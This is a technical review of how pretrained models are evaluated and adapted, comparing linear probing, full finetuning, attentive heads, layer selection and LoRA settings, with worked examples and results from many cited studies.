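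The two columns also come from quite different training recipes. For full finetuning, He and colleagues used AdamW, a base learning rate of 0.001, layer-wise decay and several techniques against overfitting. For the probe, they used another optimizer and a base learning rate of 0.1, rescaled the features, and turned off most of those techniques because they generally made the probe worse. If they had frozen the backbone and kept every other finetuning setting, the probe would have performed worse, and the reversal might have been larger.

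### How full finetuning can distort good features

So far the case against probing is that it undersells a model. Full finetuning has a weakness of its own, which appears when the test data differ from the training data. Kumar and colleagues explain it with a network of two linear layers:

f(x) = vᵀBx.

The matrix B is the backbone, Bx the features, and v the head. For one training example with correct answer y, let e = vᵀBx − y be the error and ½e² the loss. The gradients are

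- for the head: e · Bx
- for the backbone: e · v xᵀ

Because of the xᵀ in the second line, training changes the features only along directions that occur in the training inputs, however long it lasts. If a direction u is orthogonal to all the training inputs, then xᵀu = 0, so a training step at learning rate η changes the features of u by −η · e · v(xᵀu) = 0. Training also fits the head to the new features of familiar inputs, but the model applies the same head to unfamiliar inputs, whose features have not changed. Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion.

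In a small example, each input is a pair (x₁, x₂) and the correct answer is 2x₁ + 2x₂. The pretrained feature is x₁ + x₂, which is perfect for the task. In every training example, x₂ is 0. Linear probing keeps the feature fixed and learns the weight v = 2, which gives the correct answer for every input.

Full finetuning starts from v = 0 and B = (1, 1). The second entry of B never changes, because x₂ is always 0 in the training data. The first entry, b, grows together with v. With very small steps, v² and b² grow by equal amounts, so b² − v² stays at its initial value of 1. Training stops when the model's answers on the training data are right, which means vb = 2. Together, these two conditions give v ≈ 1.25 and b ≈ 1.60. The model now correctly outputs 2 for the input (1, 0), but it outputs 1.25 for (0, 1), where the right answer is also 2.

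A smaller learning rate doesn't help here, since the calculation already assumes tiny steps. Stopping early doesn't help either, because the head rises steadily from 0 to 1.25 and never reaches 2, the value required for unfamiliar inputs. Kumar and colleagues prove a general version of this, a lower bound on the error outside the training directions that holds throughout finetuning. The bound is informative when the pretrained features are good and the head starts far from a good one, as a random head usually does.

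They also prove that when the pretrained features are imperfect, full finetuning can do better on the training distribution, because it can change the features, while there may be no head that fits even that distribution with the features fixed. On this theory, full finetuning should do better on familiar data and probing on unfamiliar data.

### Training the head first

One remedy is to fit a linear probe first, then finetune the whole model starting from the probe's head. Both gradients contain the error e, so if the head is already good when finetuning begins, e is small and the features hardly move. In the example, starting from the probe's head of v = 2 makes the error zero, so nothing changes. The frozen first thousand steps in the ultrasound benchmark of Radhachandran and colleagues serve much the same purpose.

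Kumar and colleagues compared the three methods on ten pairs of training and test sets. In one pair, the training images are sketches and the test images are photographs, clip art and paintings of the same things. In another, the training set has black bears and sloth bears, while the test set has brown bears and polar bears. Most of the backbones were ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network. For full finetuning, they tried six learning rates, or three on ImageNet, and chose among them using validation data from the training distribution.

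| Method | Familiar data | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Full finetuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Linear probing | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Probing, then full finetuning | 85.7% | 68.9% |

The first two rows change order, as the theory predicts. Probing won on eight of the ten shifted test sets, and the two exceptions were designed to resemble the original data closely. The sketch dataset, where probing scored 79.7 per cent and full finetuning 55.5, accounts for a good part of probing's average lead, but probing would still lead by 5 points without it. Poor tuning doesn't seem to explain the gap either. When Kumar and colleagues chose both methods' settings using the shifted test data itself, which would not be legitimate in a real evaluation, probing still led by 67.1 per cent to 61.3.

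Probing followed by finetuning did best on both averages, and on shifted data it scored almost 10 points higher than ordinary finetuning. On ImageNet, each of the two stages ran for half as many passes through the data as ordinary finetuning, so extra compute does not explain the gain there.

In the linear model, full finetuning changes the features of familiar inputs but not those of wholly unfamiliar ones. On the animal dataset, it shifted the features of familiar images by 0.0188 on average and those of unfamiliar images by 0.0167, a difference of only about 13 per cent in the predicted direction. Some movement in the unfamiliar images' features is to be expected, because real photographs of different bears share many directions. Still, the measurement supports milder distortion than the derivation describes. The evidence for the predicted remedy was stronger, as the features moved less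 than a fifteenth as far with a probed head.

This result depends on the pretrained features being good. With an older backbone that was 10 points worse on ImageNet, full finetuning beat probing on both familiar animals (96 to 92 per cent) and unfamiliar ones (71 to 66). *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) reports that finetuning improved both accuracy and robustness on tissue images from several hospitals. Before finetuning, features from one model, Phikon-v2, grouped the images by medical centre rather than by whether they showed cancer. Afterwards, they grouped the images by biological class. Finetuning is useful here because it distorts features that are not worth preserving.

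Probing before finetuning can also be overdone, for the same reason. On satellite images, where the pretrained features seem to have been weaker, probing first gave 51.8 per cent on familiar data, compared with 56.5 per cent for ordinary finetuning. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) recommends trying several lengths of head training, because a head that already fits the training data well leaves little error to change the features during finetuning.

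The amount of training data also matters. With very few examples, even ordinary test inputs may lie outside the directions covered by the training data. *FACT* (2026), a method for finetuning on a small number of selected labels, applies the distortion argument to this case. Kumar and colleagues note that in earlier work by others, full finetuning did better than linear probing on all 11 datasets once there were more than 30 examples per class.

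### Forty backbones under attack

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) compares the protocols on a harder problem, robust finetuning, which trains a model on adversarially perturbed images so that it learns to resist them. An adversarial perturbation is a change to an image, usually too small for people to notice, that an attacker computes to make a classifier fail. The study covers 40 pretrained backbones, six small datasets and two training losses. Classic AT trains only on perturbed images, while TRADES trains on clean images and adds a penalty when the model's predictions for the clean and perturbed versions differ.

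Each combination was trained separately with linear probing for 50 epochs (passes through the training data), full finetuning for 50 epochs, and full finetuning for 5 epochs. Full finetuning used separate learning rates for the backbone and the head, and the search tuned both for every combination. A shared rate or a fixed multiplier between the two therefore can't explain the differences between backbones, though it might have explained them in the ultrasound benchmark.

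The study then measured accuracy on clean images, on three kinds of adversarial perturbation and on common faults such as blur and noise. The best combination's average accuracy across all six datasets and five conditions was 66 per cent with 50 epochs of full finetuning, 30 per cent with probing and 26 per cent with 5 epochs of full finetuning.

The best combinations also differed between the two protocols. The top eight under probing all used backbones pretrained on adversarial images. The best of these, a small transformer (DeiT-S) trained with Classic AT, ranked only 37th of 80 after 50 epochs of full finetuning. The best combination after 50 epochs, a convolutional network without adversarial pretraining, had ranked 18th under probing. This makes sense because a linear head can use whatever robustness the frozen features have but can't add much, while full finetuning can build robustness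 into the backbone.

MAE appears in this study too, at ViT-B size, alongside DINO, which like MoCo v3 learns by matching the features of different crops of an image. With Classic AT, their average accuracies were:

| Backbone | Linear probing | Full finetuning, 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| MAE | 2.3% | 35.5% |
| DINO | 8.8% | 22.1% |

The evidence that this repeats the 2021 reversal is weaker than it appears from the table. Random guessing would score about 1.8 per cent on clean images from these datasets, so the MAE probe had learned almost nothing. With TRADES there was no reversal, since MAE was ahead under both protocols. The probes may also have had too little training. The training sets held between 1,020 and 6,922 images and the batches about a thousand, so 50 epochs came to roughly 50 to 350 steps, compared with roughly 7,000 for the ImageNet probe of He and colleagues.

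The small number of training steps also explains why the 5-epoch protocol did so badly. On the smallest dataset, it amounts to five steps. Probing predicted the 50-epoch results better, particularly with TRADES, and *A Guide to Robust Generalization* recommends it as a way to find promising candidates with little compute. A short finetuning run therefore doesn't necessarily predict the results of a long one better than a probe does, even though both runs train the same weights.

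### What a probe score is good for

Probing takes little compute and can also be very stable. *Large Reported CHB-MIT Adaptation Gains Disappear with Pretrained Encoders and Matched Probes* (2026) re-examines claims about models that read EEG recordings of brain activity. In one of its analyses, a standard solver fits the linear head until it converges, and the only setting to choose is the penalty strength, from seven options. Repeated runs on the same data split gave identical scores. The large gains reported for adapting the models vanished in a comparison with properly matched probes. A badly fitted probe makes any other method look better by comparison, which is a reason to fit the probe carefully even in a study mainly about finetuning.

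In some settings a probe also predicts what finetuning will achieve. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (Mehri and Schütze, 2026) tested this on eleven language models with 2 to 27 billion weights. The experiment took 70 relations that the models already knew, such as which continent a place is in, and replaced each answer with a random word, so that every European place might go with "crab" and every Asian one with "zebra". Mehri and Schütze finetuned all of a model's weights on some of the places, without stating the rule, and checked whether it gave the right words for the others.

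Every model learned its training examples perfectly, but generalisation varied greatly between relations. Within each model, it correlated at 0.87 to 0.92 with the accuracy of a linear probe on the original relation, measured before finetuning. The correlations were still 0.70 to 0.82 after Mehri and Schütze controlled for how well the model could recall the relation, how common its subjects were in pretraining text, and the numbers of answers and training examples. This is good evidence that linear structure helps finetuning on small datasets. However, these correlations compare tasks within one model, so they don't show whether probe accuracy would rank two models correctly.

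Newer evidence is mixed on whether linear probing ranks pretraining methods in the same order as full finetuning. *CoCoT-EEG* (2026) compared three ways of pretraining a model for EEG recordings and found the same order under both protocols, so a probe would have been enough to choose the best method, unlike in the MAE case. The gap between the protocols was small for tasks close to the pretraining data.

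Probing doesn't guarantee a reliable ranking of backbones on shifted data either, even though it often beats full finetuning there. Kumar and colleagues compared two ways of training the same backbone, whereas *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (2026) compared 15 frozen backbones on images of blood cells. On data like the training data, all the linear heads scored between 0.97 and 0.99 out of 1, which leaves little room to tell backbones apart. The backbones' ranking on that data had a correlation of only 0.13 to 0.38 with their ranking on the most different dataset. The choice of layer may matter as well, since *Layer by layer, module by module* (2026) found that the final layers of vision transformers, where the probe is normally attached, suffer more from such shifts than the middle ones.

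A linear probe's score is a lower bound on what a model can do, and it can be far too low. The smaller MAE model scored 15.6 points lower with a linear probe than after finetuning. Full finetuning could in principle match any linear probe, because it could leave the backbone unchanged, but the sketch and scene-recognition results show that training doesn't reliably find that solution.

An evaluator looking for the highest score therefore has reason to try linear probing, full finetuning, and probing followed by finetuning, and to choose between them on validation data that resemble the conditions the evaluator cares about. In the experiments of Kumar and colleagues, full finetuning would usually have beaten probing on validation data from the training distribution, but it scored about 7 points lower on average on the shifted test sets.

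## The design of the head

Most backbones output more than one list of features. A vision transformer divides an image into patches, typically 196, and computes a list of features for every patch at every layer. Speech models do the same for short slices of sound. Before a linear layer can turn these features into an answer, researchers have to choose which layers to read, how to combine the patches or slices, and whether to add more processing in between. Each choice discards information, so the ranking of two backbones can reverse when only the head changes.

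Giving the head every feature from the backbone is impractical. Ramtoula, Lajoie and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Fantastic Features and Where to Find Them* that a linear head for 100 classes would need more than 181 million weights to read every patch at all 12 layers of an ordinary vision transformer, about twice as many as the backbone has.

### Which layer to read

Linear probes usually read the last layer, which may be specialised for the pretraining task. Ramtoula and colleagues fitted linear probes at every layer of vision transformers pretrained in five different ways. They used two tasks, judging distances in computer-generated scenes and reading house numbers in photographs. The best model and the best layer both depended on the task, and the best layer was sometimes in the middle of the network.

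They then built a larger head, ComBo, which compresses the features from all the layers and passes them to a small transformer. On the 19 image tasks of VTAB-1K, ComBo with a frozen backbone averaged 63.6 per cent on validation data when it read only the last layer and 76.5 per cent when it read all 12. After the backbone was adapted to each task, the last layer alone was enough, at 76.9 per cent against 76.5 for all 12. So the choice of layer can greatly lower a frozen model's score, while finetuning seems to move the useful information into the last layer.

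Even with all the layers available, the ranking of the models varied by dataset. SAM was pretrained to outline objects, and CLIP to match images with captions. SAM scored 45 points below a version of CLIP on a task with 100 kinds of everyday objects, but 2 points above it on a task about the position of a simple shape.

Comparing models by reading the same layer number in each can be as unfair as using the same learning rate for all of them. *Probing-Guided Layer Selection from Self-Supervised Speech Models for Generalizable Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) ranked the layers of several speech models by how well they separated real from fake speech. Layer 19 ranked first in XLS-R-300M but 19th in WavLM Large, where it scored about 8 points lower than the middle layers.

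SUPERB, a widely used speech benchmark, avoids fixing a layer by letting the head learn a weighted sum:

input to the head = w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … + w_N R_N,

where R₁ to R_N are the features from the N layers and the weights w are positive and add up to 1. It is tempting to read the learned weights as a measure of how useful each layer is. However, *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Speech Foundation Models* (2024), a follow-up that tested 33 models on 15 tasks, warns that they are unsuitable for this.

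### Pooling and attentive probing

After choosing a layer, the researcher has to combine the features of all the patches into a single vector, which is called pooling. Some models have a class token, an extra element that collects a summary of the whole image. It suits a linear head if pretraining shaped that summary, as in DINO, but less so if pretraining focused on the patches. The other common choice is to average the patches, which loses information about where things are in the image and dilutes a small object's features with those of the background.

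Attentive probing uses a weighted average and learns the weights. If xᵢ is the list of features for patch i, then

aᵢ = exp(q·xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(q·xⱼ)

y = Σᵢ aᵢVxᵢ

The query q is a learned list of numbers, and patches whose features match it get a larger weight aᵢ. If q is zero, the method reduces to a plain average over all patches. V is a learned matrix. A linear layer turns the pooled features y into an answer. Many versions use several queries and join their results, so that each query can pick out a different part of an object.

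Suppose an image has 100 patches and only one of them shows a bird. A "bird" feature equals 1 in that patch and 0 elsewhere, plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 in every patch. In the plain average, the signal and the noise are both 0.01, so the bird is hard to detect. Now suppose that q·x is 5 for the bird patch and 0 for the rest. The bird patch then gets 60 per cent of the weight, which raises the signal to 0.6 and the noise to 0.06. The signal becomes ten times the noise without any change to the backbone.

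Models that spread information over their patches should therefore gain most from attentive probing. *Attention, Please! Revisiting Attentive Probing Through the Lens of Efficiency* (2025) tested this on ImageNet with a method that uses 32 queries by default. Some of its results were:

| Model | Pretraining task | Linear probe | Attentive probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiT | Generate images | 32.7% | 57.0% |
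| SimMIM | Fill in hidden patches | 51.5% | 65.1% |
| MAE, ViT-B | Fill in hidden patches | 67.7% | 75.6% |
| CAPI | Predict features of hidden patches | 81.5% | 83.6% |
| BYOL | Match two views of an image | 74.3% | 75.1% |
| DINO | Match two views of an image | 77.3% | 77.8% |
| CLIP | Match images with captions | 82.3% | 83.4% |

MAE overtakes BYOL and CAPI overtakes CLIP, but most of the ranking stays the same. Only seven of the 171 pairs in the full 19-model comparison change order (Kendall's tau is about 0.91). Several of those seven pairs differ by half a point or less. All the ImageNet heads used the same learning rate because tuning each one would have taken too much compute.

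The attentive head usually has more weights than the linear one, but the extra weights don't explain most of its advantage. For the MAE model in the table, a version with a single query and no matrix V added only 768 weights to a linear head on the plain average, and raised accuracy from 66.7 to 71.7 per cent. Another version scored 70.3 per cent with about a quarter as many weights as the linear probe. Attentive probing also makes the choice of layer less important. At the sixth of MAE's 12 layers, the linear probe scored 45.8 per cent and the attentive probe 69.6.

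*Self-Distillation of Hidden Layers for Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (Lowe, Fuller and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger reversal. On iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs, the ViT-L version of MAE led CAPI by 51.8 per cent to 47.6 with a linear probe, but CAPI led by 80.7 to 76.3 with an attentive probe. On ImageNet, the paper's linear probe gave CAPI 77.6 per cent, almost 4 points less than in the table above, while the two attentive scores differed by only 0.4 points. CAPI's linear score evidently depends on details of the probe. *Cluster and Predict Latent Patches for Improved Masked Image Modeling* (2025), which introduced CAPI, used only attentive probing for image classification because the model learns no single summary of an image.

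Models pretrained on patches don't all gain equally from an attentive probe. I-JEPA works like MAE but predicts the features of hidden patches instead of their pixels. In the smallest models that Lowe and colleagues tested, I-JEPA led MAE by 2.6 points on ImageNet with a linear probe and trailed by 4.5 with an attentive one. Learned pooling weights don't always improve on plain averaging. In *Teffic-Audio* (2026), a system for detecting fake speech had an error rate of 2.27 per cent with plain averaging and 2.34 per cent with one form of attentive pooling.

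### Nine speech models with two sets of heads

Speech researchers had an early warning that model rankings could depend on the choice of head. SUPERB prescribed one simple head for each task, and by 2023 its results had become a standard way to compare new models. Zaiem, Kemiche and colleagues (2023), in *Speech Self-Supervised Representations Benchmarking*, tested whether the rankings would hold with a different head. They took nine models from the wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT, WavLM and Data2vec families, froze them, and trained two different heads on each of seven tasks. The last column of the table below gives Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones.

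| Task | First head | Second head | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribing audiobooks | Recurrent network | Conformer | 0.97 |
| Verifying a speaker's identity | X-vector network | ECAPA-TDNN | 0.75 |
| Classifying spoken requests | Average + linear | Recurrent network + linear | 0.66 |
| Transcribing Welsh | Recurrent network | Small dense network | 0.62 |
| Transcribing English conversation | Recurrent network | ContextNet | 0.56 |
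| Recognising emotion | Average + linear | ECAPA-TDNN | 0.34 |
| Transcribing Basque | Recurrent network | Small dense network | 0.15 |

In emotion recognition, HuBERT Base rose from fourth place to first, while wav2vec 2.0 Large fell from third to last. In Basque, wav2vec 2.0 Large went from the lowest error rate of the nine models to the highest. Only the audiobook ranking was stable, and it stayed nearly the same with a third head. Zaiem and colleagues suggest that the models may be biased towards this dataset, because audiobook recordings are prominent in both their pretraining and benchmarks.

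Some of the reordering may be noise, because five of the nine models scored between 71.3 and 72.6 per cent with the second emotion head. The study's full title describes it as a case for larger heads, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of size. The second Basque head had about a twentieth as many weights as the first and did much worse. In speaker verification, the second head was only about a third larger, yet it almost halved the average error rate, probably because of its design.

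Zaiem and colleagues also found that the choices of head and layer depend on each other. For four of the models, they tested each of the two emotion heads with the layer weights learned with the other. The linear head averaged 67.5 per cent with either set of weights. ECAPA-TDNN averaged 68.6 per cent with the linear head's weights and 73.4 with its own. Most of ECAPA-TDNN's advantage thus came from using layers, especially lower ones, that a linear head couldn't exploit.

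Large models also had a bigger advantage with simple heads. When classifying spoken requests, the large version of a model outscored the base version by an average of 14.2 points with the linear head and 3.3 with the recurrent one. A developer relying on the linear-head result might build a larger model when a better head on the base model would have done nearly as well.

Speech benchmarks have changed only partly since then. *An Exploration of Mamba for Speech Self-Supervised Models* (2025) still uses SUPERB's default settings, and *How Far Can the Gemma 4 Speech Encoder Go* (2026) bases its head on the same recipe, in which a light network takes a weighted sum of a frozen model's layers as input. The 2024 follow-up to SUPERB calls for careful statistical tests before ranking models. Narrower studies now often vary the protocol. *Rethinking Speech Foundation Model Fine-tuning* (2026) applies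 eight finetuning configurations to nine models on three SUPERB tasks. *Language models represent more about emphasis than they can tell you* (2026) trains three kinds of head on the same frozen features, with three runs of each. *Characterizing Frozen SSL Encoders and Backends for Cross-Domain Speech Deepfake Detection* (2026) pairs different frozen models with different heads and trains every pair the same way.

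### Whether the features or the head did the work

People usually defend small heads by saying that they test the features, whereas a large head may learn the task itself. Zaiem and colleagues reply that larger heads perform better, add little computation compared with the backbone, and in speaker verification also did better on recordings from a different dataset. Their control experiment supports both sides. In it, they trained the same heads on spectrograms, which show the strength of each sound frequency over time and involve no pretrained model.

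| Task | Pretrained models (mean), first head | Pretrained models (mean), second head | Spectrogram, first head | Spectrogram, second head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion, accuracy | 67.7% | 73.0% | 48.5% | 65.7% |
| Spoken requests, accuracy | 62.1% | 79.0% | 12.6% | 42.3% |
| Speaker verification, error rate | 5.2% | 2.8% | 9.3% | 3.4% |

The pretrained models still did better than the spectrogram on average, so their features mattered even with the larger heads. But in emotion recognition their lead shrank from 19 points to 7. With the second head, two of the nine pretrained models did worse than the spectrogram in speaker verification. A good score with that head is therefore weak evidence that the pretrained features are good.

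The gap narrows similarly in particle physics. *CLEAR* (Chen, Shang and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to recognise 100 ways a particle can decay, with and without contrastive pretraining, which paired events of the same true decay type and pulled their features together. This pretraining added 13.0 points of accuracy under a nearest-neighbour probe, 6.5 under a linear probe, 4.4 with a two-layer head and 3.8 after full finetuning. Without it, the model could learn the decay types only from the labelled examples in the test protocol, and protocols that trained more weights let it catch up further.

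A deeper head doesn't always change the results. *GENEB* (2026) compared 11 genomic models on 13 tasks, using both linear heads and heads with one hidden layer of 256 units. The top five models were the same with either head, and the average score barely changed.

Control experiments can help to separate the contributions of the features and the head, but they answer different questions:

- An untrained backbone with the same design shows how much the head can achieve with random features. Guthrie and colleagues used this floor for their satellite models, and Ramtoula and colleagues included it in their layer comparison.
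- Raw input, such as a spectrogram, shows how much the head can learn without any backbone. For text, *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) replaces a language model's internal activations with statistics about short sequences of letters.
- Shuffled labels break the link between inputs and answers. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) traces this idea to Hewitt and Liang, who in 2019 proposed reporting the difference between a probe's scores on real and random labels, called selectivity.

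*Reasoning Theater* (2026) trained probes to predict a language model's final answer to a multiple-choice question from its activations, and used shuffled labels as a check. An attentive probe reached 88.0 per cent, a linear probe 31.9 per cent, and an attentive probe trained on shuffled labels 28.2 per cent. The attentive probe's flexibility alone therefore doesn't explain its high score. The linear probe's low score is less informative, because both probes used the same learning rate and number of training passes, which may not have suited the linear one.

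A random-label control can't detect every problem. A large head that learned to recognise emotions directly from a spectrogram, without using pretrained features, would still pass because it would score well on real labels and near chance on shuffled ones. Only a control that trains the head on raw inputs or an untrained backbone would expose this.

ComBo's head shows why such a control matters. On the VTAB task of locating a simple shape, a linear probe of a standard vision transformer scored 11.2 per cent, full finetuning scored 82.6, and ComBo, with the backbone frozen, scored 89.0. The backbone's features clearly contained the shape's position. But ComBo also scored between 81.9 and 88.2 per cent with four backbones pretrained in very different ways, so perhaps nearly any backbone that keeps its patches in order would give similar scores. Running the same head on an untrained backbone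 would test this.

### How far to train the head before finetuning

In full finetuning, the head also affects how the backbone changes. In the linear model of Kumar and colleagues, a head with a small initial error distorts the pretrained features less. The head's weights also set the direction in which the features move, so a random head at first moves them in arbitrary directions.

Ren, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *How to Prepare Your Task Head for Finetuning*, extend this analysis to deeper networks and call the initial error "energy". For a classifier, the energy is the average distance between the model's predicted probabilities and the correct answers. With two classes, the energy is 0.71 if the head gives the correct class a probability of 0.5, and 0.014 if it gives a probability of 0.99. Such a low energy is desirable only if the features already suit the task.

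To find the best amount, Ren and colleagues trained heads for between 0 and 200 epochs before releasing the backbone, and chose the length by validation score. Four of their ten comparisons were:

| Pretraining | Task | Untrained head | 200 epochs | Chosen length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, no labels (MoCo) | Flowers | 77.0 | 84.9 | 86.8 |
| CIFAR-10, with labels | Flowers | 60.7 | 44.0 | 63.7 |
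| ImageNet, with labels | STL10 (objects) | 97.5 | 97.4 | 97.7 |
| Molecules, with labels | Tox21 (toxicity) | 81.3 | 79.7 | 83.3 |

Long head training improves performance in the first row and greatly reduces it in the second. CIFAR-10 has small images of only ten kinds of object, so features learned from it probably needed to change a lot before they could distinguish flowers. The untrained head beat the 200-epoch head in six of the ten comparisons. The chosen length beat both in all ten, though by less than a point in seven. The best length usually came before the head's training accuracy levelled off, so training until that point would usually be too long.

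Other settings of the head also change the energy. A linear head may fit the training data too poorly to protect good features. On a dataset of sketches, replacing it with a two-layer head raised training accuracy before finetuning from 78 to 95 per cent. The features then changed less during finetuning, and final accuracy rose from 61.5 to 63.8 per cent. If the head fits the data almost perfectly, Ren and colleagues suggest training it on softened labels, for example with 90 per cent of the target on the correct class and the rest spread evenly over all the classes. Finetuning on the ordinary labels then leaves some error to drive changes in the backbone.

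A more drastic option is to reset the last blocks of the backbone to random weights and train them as part of the head. With a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, resetting the last three blocks raised accuracy on quick line drawings from 59.7 to 68.1 per cent, but lowered it on photographs from 78.1 to 76.7. Probably the simple features of the early layers were useful for classifying the drawings, and the pretrained features of the later layers were a hindrance. An evaluator who always kept the whole backbone would have underestimated this model's accuracy on drawings by about 8 points.

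## Low-rank adapters compared with full finetuning

LoRA is a middle option between training only a head and retraining the whole backbone. With suitable settings, it often scores as high as full finetuning, but poor settings can make either method look clearly better than the other.

### What rank, scaling and placement do

A rank-r LoRA correction, (α/r)BAx, can respond to at most r features of the input and change the output along at most r directions. Suppose the ideal change to a layer would strengthen one direction by 3 and an unrelated direction by 1. A rank-1 correction can make the larger change but has to leave out the smaller one, while a rank-2 correction can make both.

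A small rank is therefore enough if the task needs changes in few directions. Kutlusan and Li (2026), in *Medical Image Segmentation*, tested this on DINOv2-Small, an image model with 22.1 million weights, which they finetuned to outline polyps in colonoscopy images. They kept only the strongest directions of the change that full finetuning had made to each weight matrix. Keeping 32 directions lowered the Dice score by at most 0.007 on any of five test sets, while keeping four lowered it by up to 0.053.

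The scaling factor α/r determines how the size of the correction depends on the rank. The product BA is a sum of r terms, each the product of a column of B and the matching row of A. At the first training step, the expected change in each term doesn't depend on r. If α is constant, dividing by r turns the sum into an average, so the total change doesn't depend on r either. If α increases in proportion to r, so does the total change.

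The choice of scaling therefore affects the best learning rate. Chen, Villar and Hayou (2026), in *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning*, analysed a simplified optimizer in the limit of wide layers and large ranks. With the usual starting values, and at learning rates near the best one, the change in a layer's output grows in proportion to

(α/r) × η² × r × n,

where n is the width of the layer. The learning rate η appears squared because both A and B move. If α/r is constant, a rank four times as high needs half the learning rate to produce the same change. If α is constant, r cancels out and the best rate is the same for every rank. Experiments with language and image models broadly confirmed both predictions, although the best rates at different ranks still varied by up to about a factor of two when α was constant.

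LoRA's performance also depends on which layers it is applied to. In *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), the AI company Thinking Machines compared LoRA on the attention layers with LoRA on the feed-forward layers, which sit between the attention layers and hold most of the weights. On Llama-3.1-8B, attention-only LoRA at rank 256 did worse than feed-forward-only LoRA at rank 128, although both trained about 0.25 billion weights. Applying LoRA to both kinds of layer did no better than applying it to the feed-forward layers alone.

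### Why LoRA needs a higher learning rate

In the same experiments, the best learning rate for LoRA was about ten times the best rate for full finetuning. Thinking Machines tried a range of rates with both methods on 14 Llama and Qwen models, then fitted a formula to the results and estimated the ratio at 9.8. For runs of fewer than about 100 steps, preliminary evidence suggested a ratio closer to 15.

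LoRA needs a higher learning rate partly because B starts at zero. While B is tiny, changes to A have almost no effect on the output, so LoRA learns slowly at first and speeds up as B grows. That would explain why short runs need an even higher rate, but it doesn't explain the factor of ten. A simple calculation by Thinking Machines predicts a ratio equal to the model's width divided by 2α. With their α of 32, the ratio would be 64 for a model of width 4,096. The theory of Chen, Villar and Hayou predicts that the ratio grows with the square root of the width, but the fitted ratio did not depend on width.

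The ratio also depends on the starting values. Chen, Villar and Hayou started A at zero and B at random values, the reverse of the usual arrangement, with a scaling factor of 1. For most of their models, the best learning rate was about the same as for full finetuning. An evaluator could use this set-up to search for a good learning rate with LoRA, which needs less than half the memory, and then reuse that rate for full finetuning.

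With the usual starting values, using the same learning rate for LoRA and full finetuning can put either method at a disadvantage. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Primer* warns that people often mistakenly keep their old learning rate when they switch from full finetuning to LoRA.

### When LoRA matches full finetuning

Thinking Machines compared full finetuning with LoRA at ranks from 1 to 512, tuning the learning rate separately for every condition. On instruction-following and reasoning datasets, high-rank LoRA and full finetuning lowered the loss at almost the same pace. LoRA at low ranks kept up at first but then fell behind, and the lower the rank, the sooner this happened.

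"LoRA Without Regret" concludes that LoRA matches full finetuning when it covers all the layers, especially the feed-forward ones, and has enough trainable weights to store what the data teach. Earlier research suggests that a network can store about 2 bits per weight, so a rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B, which has 3 million weights, could hold about 6 million bits. In one experiment, the model practised on 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each, and learned only whether each answer was right. At one bit per attempt, that is 320,000 bits, well within the adapter's estimated capacity, and rank 1 matched full finetuning. Training on worked examples can supply up to about 1 bit per token, so a dataset of 100 million tokens could exceed the same adapter's capacity many times over.

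mlsquare's *Reproducing LoRA without Regret* repeated some of these experiments on Qwen3-4B. LoRA again matched full finetuning when there was little data, and its best rate was again about ten times higher.

There are exceptions even when both conditions hold. On a set of 10,000 reasoning examples, large batches hurt LoRA more than they hurt full finetuning, and a higher rank didn't help. With a model of 1 billion weights, high-rank LoRA did better than full finetuning on one dataset and worse on another. The comparisons on worked examples also measured loss rather than the share of correct answers. Loss is less noisy, but most evaluations don't report it.

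Models with equal scores on the finetuning task can also differ in other ways. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, found that LoRA adds strong new directions to the weight matrices, while full finetuning does not. Models finetuned with LoRA forgot less of what they had learned in pretraining than fully finetuned models did, and most of their forgetting came from these directions. Weakening the directions improved a model's predictions of pretraining text and barely affected its score on the finetuning task.

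### How much better the improved versions of LoRA are

Researchers have proposed many variants of LoRA, often with large reported gains. DoRA reportedly improved on plain LoRA by 37.2 per cent on commonsense questions, and LoFT reportedly improved on DoRA by a further 40 per cent. Lee and colleagues examined 64 papers, 54 from major conferences and journals and 10 prominent or recent preprints, to check how carefully researchers had tuned hyperparameters in such comparisons. Forty-six papers reported results at a fixed learning rate, and only one considered learning rate, batch size and rank together.

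Lee and colleagues then compared plain LoRA with nine variants. Five change the starting values of A and B, three change how the correction enters the layer's computation, and one changes the optimizer. The researchers tested four language models, with 0.6 to 13 billion weights, at learning rates spanning three orders of magnitude. The tasks were mathematics, commonsense questions, programming and following instructions, though they did not test every model on every task.

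On mathematics with the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, the best scores of all ten methods, averaged over three runs, were within 0.84 points of each other, but the methods reached them at very different learning rates. The best rate was ten times lower for PiSSA than for plain LoRA, and about 18 times lower for OLoRA and LoRA-GA, roughly as expected from their steeper initial curvature.

For the larger models, Lee and colleagues mostly compared plain LoRA with four of the variants. On mathematics, the gap between the best and worst peaks was 0.52 points for Gemma-3-1B, 0.43 for Llama-2-7B and 1.81 for Llama-2-13B. On programming, the gap was 1.75 points for Llama-2-7B. The table gives some of the Gemma-3-1B results at rank 128 and a batch size of 64.

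| Method | Rate 0.00002 | Rate 0.0002 | Rate 0.00063 | Rate 0.002 | Best rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain LoRA | 9.1% | 17.5% | 20.5% | 13.3% | 20.5% |
| DoRA | 9.2% | 17.7% | 20.8% | 13.5% | 20.8% |
| MiLoRA | 11.3% | 19.6% | 19.6% | 13.7% | 20.0% |
| PiSSA | 13.7% | 20.7% | 19.1% | 9.6% | 20.7% |

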